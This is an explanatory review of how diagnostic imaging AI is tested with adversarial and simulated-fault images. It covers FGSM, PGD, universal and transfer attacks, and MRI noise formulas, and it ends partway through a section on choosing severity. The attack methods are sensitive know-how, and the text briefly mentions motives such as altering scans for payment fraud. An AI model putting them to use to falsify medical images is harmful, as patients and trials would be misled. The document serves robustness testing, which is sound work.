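# Adversarial and Perturbed Medical Images for Testing Diagnostic AI

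## How diagnostic imaging AI is tested, and what an adversarial test sample is

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that estimates from a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram, whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers usually test it on images from patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established. An adversarial test sample is an image that someone alters or generates so that a model is likely to get it wrong, and then uses to test that model. The alteration may be a shift of a few grey levels that no radiologist would notice, an imitation of a scanner fault, or a tumour that a second AI system adds to an image of a healthy lung. Researchers make such images because ordinary test sets contain few of the cases where a model fails. How well these images represent real patients is much less settled.

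### Inputs, outputs and scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a CT scan is a stack of such grids. The model, nearly always a neural network, turns those numbers into a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicion of disease. Someone picks a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. Segmentation models instead label each pixel, for example as tumour or not tumour, and testers measure how well the resulting outline overlaps with one that an expert drew.

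Developers set aside test images from patients whose images were not used in training. They have to split the data by patient rather than by image, because two X-rays of the same person look alike and a model trained on one will do too well on the other. Each test patient has a reference standard, which is the accepted evidence of their condition, such as a biopsy result or several years of follow-up.

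Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a patient raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a single pair of values depends on the threshold as well as the model. Testers therefore also plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and testers report the area under it (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

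All of these numbers depend on the reference standard, sometimes drastically. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on images from 115,973 women in the UK screening programme. When they counted every cancer found within 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader. Counting only the cancers found at the original screening raised the system's sensitivity to 0.913. The 39-month count includes tumours found up to three years later, some of which were probably not visible on the mammogram.

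### What the usual test can miss

An average can hide a lot. Suppose a model catches 84% of diseased patients, and 47% of those patients are women. Every patient it misses could be a woman. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, put this worst case into a formula:

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

Here $S$ is the overall sensitivity and $x$ is the subgroup's share of the patients. With the figures above, sensitivity could be as low as 66% among women, and as low as zero in a group that makes up 14% of patients. Nothing suggests that any real product's misses are concentrated in one subgroup like this, but an overall figure cannot rule it out, and checking requires many patients. For tuberculosis detection at 10% prevalence, Walston and colleagues estimate that about 1,400 patients of each sex are needed.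 Few studies of any disease report results by subgroup. Of 545 studies that validated commercial radiology products, 77 gave both patient counts and results by sex, age or ethnicity.

Even a full breakdown of results by sex and age may miss groups of images on which a model performs poorly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. The AUROC was 0.86 overall, 0.86 for men and 0.85 for women. They then used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups, based on the model's predictions and on features that a separate, non-medical network extracted from each image. In one group the AUROC was only 0.67. In another, where men with a high body mass index were overrepresented, sensitivity was 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the whole test set.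 The method somewhat exaggerates these extremes, because sorting partly by the model's own predictions tends to separate high-scoring images from low-scoring ones. Still, several groups differed in ways that none of the dataset's recorded patient or scan details explained, so no conventional subgroup table would have shown them.

Imaging equipment can also change an AI's results. In the mammography study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI recalled 6.3% of women when the images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% when they came from a newer one by the same manufacturer. When the team installed the system at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold set on 2016 data, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. The AUROC stayed at 0.98, so the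 system still ranked images about as well as before, and a tester who looked only at the AUROC would have missed the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) also shows that equipment matters, since the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three machine types had its own threshold.

Other findings are hard to see or barely appear in a small test set. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial detector of blood clots in the lungs. The manufacturer had reported 94.9% sensitivity on 499 cases, but sensitivity was 86.8% across 30,678 scans from a 17-facility health system. It was 99.3% for clots that straddle the main fork of the lung artery and 72.9% for clots in the smallest branches. Mansuri and colleagues say the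 drop from 94.9% is only illustrative, because the patients differed and the software version may have too. The gradient by clot size doesn't have that problem, since it comes from a single hospital system and a single set of labels.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

These problems extend beyond a few prototypes. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). All but 61 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

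Trials in patients are scarce. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every device on the FDA's list up to December 2025 and could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three of those trials measured patient outcomes such as death or serious illness. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summary pages, so it will have missed some trials, though probably not enough to change the conclusion.

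The public summaries also contain little detail about ordinary accuracy testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023 and found a sample size for 46.7% of them (median 300) and patient demographics for 4.5%. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 more recent summaries for evidence of trustworthiness and found none in 586. Of the other 519, 57.6% reported something under the heading of robustness, mostly repeatability, which is whether the device gives the same answer twice. Repeatability reveals little about how a device handles a blurred image or an unfamiliar scanner. A manufacturer may have given the FDA more information than the public summary contains.

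### Three questions a made image can answer

Testers who make their own images can look for failures that a sample of patient images happens to miss. They do this for different purposes, and a good result on a test designed for one purpose is weak evidence of how the AI would perform on tests designed for the others.

One purpose is to test security by finding the worst an opponent could do. The tester searches for the most damaging change within some limit, usually by computing pixel changes that target the model. The images need not resemble anything a scanner would produce by accident. A failure shows that a harmful image exists, and the failure rate depends on how hard the tester searched.

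Tests can also measure everyday reliability, meaning how well the model copes with ordinary variation. Noise, blur and wrong exposure occur without an attacker, and testers simulate them without using information about the model. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) calls a model robust if it stays accurate under such variations, and reserves the word "generalisation" for accuracy on data from hospitals and scanners that are new to the model. Estimating an expected error rate from these test results also requires knowing how often each fault occurs in practice.

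The last thing to test is how the model handles rare cases. A hospital may have only two cases of an unusual tumour a year, but a generative model can add one to a thousand scans within hours. The test is valid only if the generated tumours look like real ones, because a diagnostic model that misses an implausible tumour hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

An early experiment shows how much the first two answers can differ. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) proposed routinely testing medical models with adversarial images, and compared networks that outline brain structures on MRI scans. They scored each network by its Dice overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 means a perfect match.

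| Network | Unaltered scans | Simulated MRI noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The noise and the adversarial changes altered the scans by about the same amount on a standard measure of image similarity. The two networks performed about equally well on clean scans. Noise barely lowered DenseNet's score, but adversarial changes of similar size lowered it by almost 0.2 points. The exact values are not very reliable because there were only 27 brain scans, a fifth of them used for testing, but the gap between the last two columns is large.

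### Changes that keep the diagnosis and changes that alter it

Each test image needs a correct answer, and the source of that answer depends on how the image was changed. If a tester slightly changes the pixel values in a photograph of a biopsy-confirmed skin cancer, the patient still has cancer, so the biopsy result is still the correct answer. The model should give the same output as before, and a different output counts as a failure. The same applies to a counterfactual image that shows a patient's scan as another scanner might have recorded it.

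Adding a lesion reverses this, because the correct answer is now supposed to change from "no nodule" to "nodule", and the model fails if its output stays the same. No biopsy can confirm the new answer, because no patient has that nodule. The answer depends on what the tester intended and on any later checks, such as asking radiologists what they see. Removing a lesion is also difficult because traces of it may remain.

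The line between image changes that preserve the diagnosis and those that alter it is not always clear. Blur is meant to preserve the diagnosis, but enough of it will erase a small nodule. The patient is still ill, but the image no longer contains the evidence, so it is debatable whether a model that finds nothing has made a mistake or the tester has spoiled the image.

### How generative models make images

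Many made images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ makes images, and the discriminator $D$ tries to tell them from real ones. Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a list of random numbers $z$ and let the generator turn it into an image $G(z)$.
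2. Show the discriminator a mixture of real and generated images. For each it puts out a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that its estimates improve.
4. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real.

Osuala and colleagues give the objective for the whole contest, here with a misprint corrected:

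$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator is trained to increase $V$, and the generator to decrease it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken in the first term over real images $x$ from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ (in practice, the training set) and in the second over random inputs $z$ from a simple noise distribution $p_z$. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate for a real image, and $D(G(z))$ is its estimate for a generated one. Both logarithms are at most zero. The first term approaches zero when the discriminator rates real images near 1, and the second when it rates generated images near 0. The generator affects only the second term. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones. The discriminator's best output is then ½ for every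 image, and $V$ equals $2\log\tfrac{1}{2}$, about −1.39. In practice, training often fails to converge to this point.

This formula includes neither the diagnostic model under test nor a term for disease. "Adversarial" here describes the contest between $G$ and $D$, and a GAN image becomes an adversarial test sample only when someone selects or steers it to make a diagnostic model fail. Later variants give both networks a label such as "malignant", or give the generator an existing scan instead of random numbers so that it can add a lesion to a particular patient's image. The label then records what the tester requested, which may not match what the image shows.

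Diffusion models also generate images, but they train a single network instead of two competing ones. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until almost nothing of the original remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise in an image at any stage. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats until a clean image emerges. A text description or another image can guide each step. The program can also start from a real scan with only some noise added, which keeps the patient's broad anatomy while changing details.

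### White-box and black-box access

A tester's options also depend on their access to the diagnostic model. A tester with white-box access has the network's structure and learned weights, and can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would change the score. Manufacturers have white-box access to their own products. Outside researchers and hospitals usually have black-box access, which means they can only submit images and see the output. A black-box tester can try many variants of an image and keep those that change the output, or can build adversarial images on a stand-in model and check whether they also fool the target model.

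Paschali and colleagues tested three networks that classify photographs of skin lesions, using images built to fool a stand-in network. MobileNet classified 80% of unaltered images correctly, but only 33.5% of images built with a simple one-step method to fool InceptionV3. Images made with two subtler methods transferred much less well, and MobileNet's accuracy on them was between 66% and 74%, whichever network was the stand-in. So a model may pass a black-box test because the images did not transfer, and still fail badly against someone who has its weights.

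## Pixel changes computed to make a model fail

A tester with white-box access can calculate which change to each pixel would most worsen a model's answer. The calculation is nearly the same as in training. During training, a program scores the model's answer with a loss function, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To build an adversarial test sample, the tester keeps the weights fixed, computes slopes for the pixels instead, and changes the image to raise the loss.

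### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$, then a small change $\eta$ to the image gives approximately

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

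The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single pixel may change. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, and that term is largest when the pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. The best single step is therefore

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\nabla_x J$ is the list of pixel slopes and "sign" replaces each slope by +1 or −1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ is one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image. Some studies scale brightness from −1 to 1, which makes the same $\varepsilon$ half a grey level, so budgets from different papers are not always comparable.

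A change of one grey level sounds harmless, and for any one pixel it is. The damage comes from adding up many of them. Take the simplest diagnostic model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the logit, and the model converts it to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. A greyscale image of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image of a patient with cancer gets a logit of 1, which is a probability of 0.73. Now move every pixel by one grey level against the sign of its weight. Each pixel lowers the logit by only 0.00004, but they all push the same way:

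$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.97$$

The logit drops to −0.97 and the probability to about 0.28. At a threshold of 0.5, the model now misses the cancer.

Random noise of the same size, with each pixel equally likely to go up or down, has much less effect because most of the changes cancel. The logit moves by a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50{,}176} \times 0.01/255 \approx 0.009$, which shifts the probability by about 0.002. The computed pattern moves the logit by 224 times that amount. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image.

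Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A more complex network misread 89.4% of FGSM digits. Adding random noise of the same size to its training images was a poor defence, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%. Adding FGSM images with their correct labels to the training set, which is called adversarial training, cut it to 17.9%.

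The worked example explains how invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully describe deep networks, which are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' behaviour along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that a network is roughly linear around each image.

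### Many small steps

Because the slopes change as the image changes, a single large step may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes them as it goes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. The program usually starts from a random point within the limit and takes 10 to 100 steps.

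Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM and PGD as two ways to search for the highest loss within the budget. No known method is guaranteed to find it for a deep network. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Another gradient-based search is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, though there could still be rare images with higher losses that such searches miss.

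### Patterns that work on many images or many models

In the linear example, the best pattern depends on the weights and not on the image, so one fixed pattern lowers the score of every patient. A deep network has different slopes for every image, and it is more surprising that fixed patterns work there too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They looked for one pattern $\eta$, within the budget, such that

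$$P_x\big(f(x+\eta) \neq f(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\delta$ is the share of images allowed to escape. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the search. The program goes through a set of training images, computes a small change that pushes an image into another class, adds it to the running pattern and shrinks the pattern back to the budget. After several passes, a single pattern fools the network on most images. The patterns also carried over to other networks. They are sometimes faintly visible, and the original authors called them "quasi-imperceptible".

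An attacker with a universal pattern doesn't need to compute a new one for each patient. The formula counts all changed answers, including wrong answers that become right.

The other way to save effort is to compute the changes on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. How well this works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues varied the resemblance systematically in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), using photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The budget was about 2.5 grey levels. Their target models, all trained from random starting weights, had these AUROCs, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over two network designs:

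| Substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Starting weights mattered even more for retinal images. Many medical networks start with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When the target and the substitute both started from ImageNet weights and shared a design and training images, the target's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, so practically every diseased eye scored below every healthy one. When the substitute had a different design and started from random weights, the target's AUROC was still 0.86.

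To control for ordinary image damage, Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled each computed pattern's pixel changes into random positions, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their arrangement. On lymph node images, PGD patterns at the same budget lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56, while the shuffled ones left it at 0.87. On retinal images, FGSM patterns at three times that budget still lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73 after shuffling, so part of the effect there came from ordinary image damage.

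### Using attacks to compare models

Testing on adversarial images can change how models rank, as it did in a 2018 skin-lesion experiment by Paschali and colleagues. They used 1,300 photographs of ten kinds of lesion and kept half for testing. On unaltered photographs, InceptionV4 was right 81% of the time, MobileNet 80% and InceptionV3 71%. They then tested each network on nine sets of adversarial images, made with three methods on three substitute models. Average accuracy fell to 63% for InceptionV4, 56% for MobileNet and 64% for InceptionV3. InceptionV3, the least accurate network on unaltered photographs, was now about as accurate as InceptionV4.

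As with the brain scans, clean accuracy did not predict robustness. The averages are harder to interpret because they combine FGSM with the two subtler methods, which did much less damage. Including more weak attacks would have raised every network's average robustness score, even with the networks unchanged.

In the larger oncology study, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained a network called VGG16 to tell cancer from non-cancer. They had 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI, and used a third of each set for testing. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still correct at $\varepsilon = 0.004$, about one grey level.

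| | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.4 | 76.4 | 93.6 |
| FGSM | 31.1 | 24.5 | 43.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 25.6 | 23.9 | 6.4 |

At half that budget, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 27% to 68% on CT, from 28% to 63% on mammograms and from 24% to 87% on MRI. The three higher figures were still below the accuracy on unaltered images, and the benefit shrank as the budget grew.

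### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Testing the MRI model only with FGSM would give 43% accuracy under attack, but PGD with the same budget reduced accuracy to 6%. When an attack fails, there may still be a harmful change within the budget that the search did not find. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues attacked a melanoma classifier by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The classifier's accuracy was 30% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD.

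Restricting the attacker's access to a model can also make it look more robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, which had full access to the network, and 64% when the altered images were computed on a substitute network. Setting too low a limit on the pixel changes also makes a model look more robust, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, while too high a limit makes the changes visible.

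FGSM is sometimes stronger than PGD, however. In the retina experiments, FGSM images transferred better, and at a budget of 0.02 they lowered the target's AUROC to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PGD. PGD probably fits its changes too closely to the substitute. Testers who want a credible figure therefore run several attacks and count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. AutoAttack, a widely used package, combines attacks in this way, and the tester doesn't need to tune their settings.

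### What the attack success rate leaves out

Many studies summarize the result as the attack success rate, the share of initially correct cases that the model gets wrong after the alteration. In the oncology study, PGD left 6.36% accuracy on MRI, and the model had been wrong on exactly 6.36% of the unaltered images. On mammograms at the largest budget, both figures were 23.57%. The software probably pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, which, with two classes, makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. If so, the attack success rate was 100% in both cases, and the remaining accuracy did not reflect any robustness.

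Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that the rate alone is a poor measure of risk. They combined four medical datasets, seven networks, seven attacks and five perturbation budgets into 3,500 test configurations. The success rate hardly changed with the budget. For conventional image networks attacked through a substitute model, it stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Across all configurations, its correlation with each of three measures of image change was at most 0.11 in absolute value.

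The flat line is weaker evidence than it seems, because Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images. They also defined success as the share of all inputs that the network got wrong after the alteration, which includes images it would have got wrong anyway. A network that has never learned the task gets most images wrong even without an alteration. In the studies where the models were trained on the medical task, the budget mattered a great deal. In the oncology study, PGD left the MRI model 61% accurate at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 6% accurate at 0.004.

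Their recommendation to report several measures is still right, for simpler reasons. A success rate of 50% leaves a model that began at 95% accuracy with 47.5%, and one that began at 60% with 30%. The rate also gives the same weight to a cancer that the model now misses and a healthy patient whom it now flags. It doesn't show the budget, the number of steps or the tester's access to the model, and without those a reader can't tell whether a low rate reflects a robust model or a weak attack.

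### Are medical models unusually fragile?

The idea that medical models are especially easy to fool dates from the first years of this research. According to Curl and colleagues, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that small changes could flip the output of classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. Ma and colleagues then ran strong attacks on three medical tasks, which succeeded more than 99% of the time with budgets below 1/255, whereas attacks on everyday photographs, they wrote, often needed more than 8/255. They suggested that the abundant fine texture in medical images draws the network's attention away from the lesion, and that networks designed for a thousand kinds of object are too complex for a task with two answers, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image.

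The comparison is flawed because it mixes two kinds of attack. The figure for everyday photographs came from targeted attacks, which must make the model give one particular wrong answer. The medical attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted, and with two classes there is only one wrong answer. Untargeted attacks on everyday photographs also work with small budgets. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. One of the three medical models also performed poorly before any attack. The chest X-ray classifier was 94% accurate on unaltered images but had an AUROC of 0.61, so most of its accuracy probably came from labelling nearly every image healthy.

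Joel and colleagues ran their own controls, applying the same attacks to medical and non-medical images. PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ lowered the accuracy of the medical models by 48 to 69 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a CIFAR-10 model and less than 0.1 for a handwritten-digit model. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of medical content from that of image size, because the CT and MRI images measured 224×224 pixels and the mammograms 116×116, while the everyday photographs and digits measured 32×32. In the linear example, cutting the image to 32×32 with the same weights would shrink the computed shift in the logit from 1.97 to 0.04. Real networks would learn different weights for smaller images, so this calculation cannot be used to correct the results.

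The attacker's access to the model also affects the results. Ma and colleagues had the models' weights. When Bortsova and colleagues instead computed the changes on substitute models, the changes became visible before the attacks reached their full effect, and they concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in that setting. A fair comparison would train the same network on medical and everyday images of the same size, with equally many classes, and attack both in the same way. None of these studies did that. Medical and ordinary models are both fragile under white-box attack, but the claim that medical models are more fragile remains unproven. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still repeats the claim and cites the oncology percentages without mentioning the difference in image size.

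### What a pattern that no scanner makes can measure

Scanner noise is not computed from a model's gradient. In the linear example, random noise would have to move the logit by more than 100 standard deviations to turn the cancer into a miss, so ordinary noise would never cause this failure. Paschali and colleagues conceded that their images may not arise in practice. Ma and colleagues found that the computed changes shifted the network's attention to regions unrelated to the lesion, and they warned against using such images uncritically to evaluate medical models.

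Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose a different quantity for this reason. Where PGD looks for the single worst change $\delta$ within the budget, they ask how often the model stays right when chance picks the change:

$$R(x,\varepsilon) = P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

The linear model scores almost 1 on this measure with random sign noise, even though a single computed pattern defeats it. The measure is closer to what a hospital wants to know, provided that the sampled changes match those that occur in hospitals. The choice of changes greatly affects the result. Zhang and colleagues simulated ordinary image faults instead of independent pixel noise, and a network that was 90.7% accurate on clean tissue images was only 40.2% accurate under motion blur.

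The objection that no scanner would produce these images matters little for security testing, because an attacker can make them. Bortsova and colleagues describe possible motives, such as a clinic altering scans to justify payment for treatment or a company biasing the outcome of a drug trial. The attacker would need to access the image between the scanner and the model, which someone inside the hospital might be able to do.

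The more interesting reply concerns reliability. It holds that an attack works because the model relies on patterns that it shouldn't, and that the same patterns will let it down in ordinary use. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. They call a feature nonrobust if it helps to predict the answer but a tiny computed change can make it point to another class. To find out whether models learn such features, they did the following:

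1. Train a network normally.
2. Take each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a class at random, and use 100 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ to make the network output that class.
3. Give the altered image the label of that class. To a specialist, the result looks like an ordinary image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

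The new network reached 59% accuracy on nine types of bowel tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. If the computed changes were meaningless noise, it would have done no better than guessing. The invisible patterns therefore carry information about the diagnosis that also applies to test images the network has never seen.

Mouton and colleagues then used adversarial training to discourage networks from relying on these patterns. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in percent. The corrupted images had simulated faults such as noise, blur and altered contrast.

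| Task | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | Standard | 88.6 | 24.9 | 0 |
| Bowel tissue | Adversarial | 76.1 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6 | 60.9 | 59.0 |

The middle column is the best evidence that pixel attacks are relevant to everyday reliability. Training against these attacks, whose patterns no scanner makes, also helped with the kinds of faults scanners produce on four of the five tasks, the exception being pneumonia. The evidence is limited because the images were only 32×32 pixels, the faults were simulated, and the researchers did not try training on corrupted images directly, which might have worked as well or better. Nonrobust features can sometimes be worth using, since they raised accuracy by up to 12 points on images like those in the training set. A hospital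 whose equipment never changed might reasonably want those points, although its doctors would have no way to check which features the model was using.

The loss of accuracy may be partly avoidable. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant difference in AUROC between standard and adversarially trained chest X-ray models. The researchers used a large training set and dual batch normalisation, which normalises the network's activations separately for real and adversarial images. They suspect that earlier groups lost accuracy by normalising both kinds of image together.

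Joel and colleagues found a more direct link between attacks and ordinary mistakes. For each test image, they measured the smallest PGD budget that changed the model's answer, then removed the 20% that were easiest to flip. Accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammograms and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. They suggest sending the easily flipped images to a radiologist. These images usually have scores near the threshold, so a hospital might get much the same benefit by referring cases with borderline scores, without running an attack.

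## Simulated scanner faults and simulated patients

Scanner faults have known physical causes, so a tester can imitate them without any information about the model. The simplest way is to apply a formula for one fault, such as noise or blur, to a clean patient image. A tester can also simulate the patient and compute the image that a scanner would record. Neither method searches for the model's weak points, but the resulting failures look more like ones a hospital might see.

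### Imitating a fault with a formula

The right faults to imitate depend on the equipment. X-ray images turn grainy when too few X-rays reach the detector, and too dark or too bright when the exposure is wrong. Movement causes blur, and JPEG compression adds blocky patterns. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) uses a separate list of faults for each of 12 medical image collections. For example, it adds air bubbles and stain deposits to images of microscope slides, and adds to skin photographs the black corners that a dermatoscope (a handheld skin magnifier) leaves.

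MRI has faults of its own because the scanner doesn't record a picture directly. It measures the strengths of many wave patterns, recorded in a grid called k-space, and a computer adds the patterns up to make the picture. One wrong value in k-space puts stripes across the whole image, and a patient who moves during the scan leaves faint displaced copies called ghosts.

Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, give formulas for seven kinds of MRI corruption. Their noise formula follows from the fact that an MRI signal has two components. Random noise affects both, and the picture shows only the combined size. If $I$ is the clean brightness of a voxel (a 3D pixel) on a scale from 0 to 1, the noisy brightness is

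$$I' = \sqrt{(I + \sigma\epsilon_1)^2 + (\sigma\epsilon_2)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. This is Rician noise. Unlike ordinary random noise, it brightens dark areas. In the air around the head, where $I = 0$, the average becomes $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 0.125 when $\sigma = 0.1$. A bright voxel with $I = 0.8$ rises on average by less than 0.01, so the image loses contrast as well as becoming grainy.

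The bias field is a slow change in brightness across the scan, which the formula imitates by multiplying each voxel by a factor that shrinks with distance from the centre:

$$I' = I\,(1 - \lambda r^2), \qquad r^2 = a^2 + b^2 + c^2$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the voxel's distances from the centre along the three axes, each as a fraction of the scan's length in that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At the weakest setting that Mielcarz and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.6$, a voxel in the middle of a side keeps 85% of its brightness and one in a corner keeps 55%. At the strongest, $\lambda = 1.4$, the factor for the corners is −0.05, which is physically meaningless, and the program sets those voxels to black. This matters little because the corners of a head scan usually contain air, but it shows that a formula can produce faults unlike the ones it is meant to imitate.

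Some formulas are only rough imitations. Mielcarz and colleagues produce ghosts by weakening every third line of k-space, which creates displaced copies of the head but doesn't model a head that moves during the scan.

### Choosing the severity

Every formula has a strength setting that someone has to choose. Most medical benchmarks follow Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who in 2019 tested classifiers of everyday photographs on 15 corruptions at five severity levels each. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that such benchmarks define each level by a fixed parameter value, whereas image-quality datasets define levels by the differences viewers can see.

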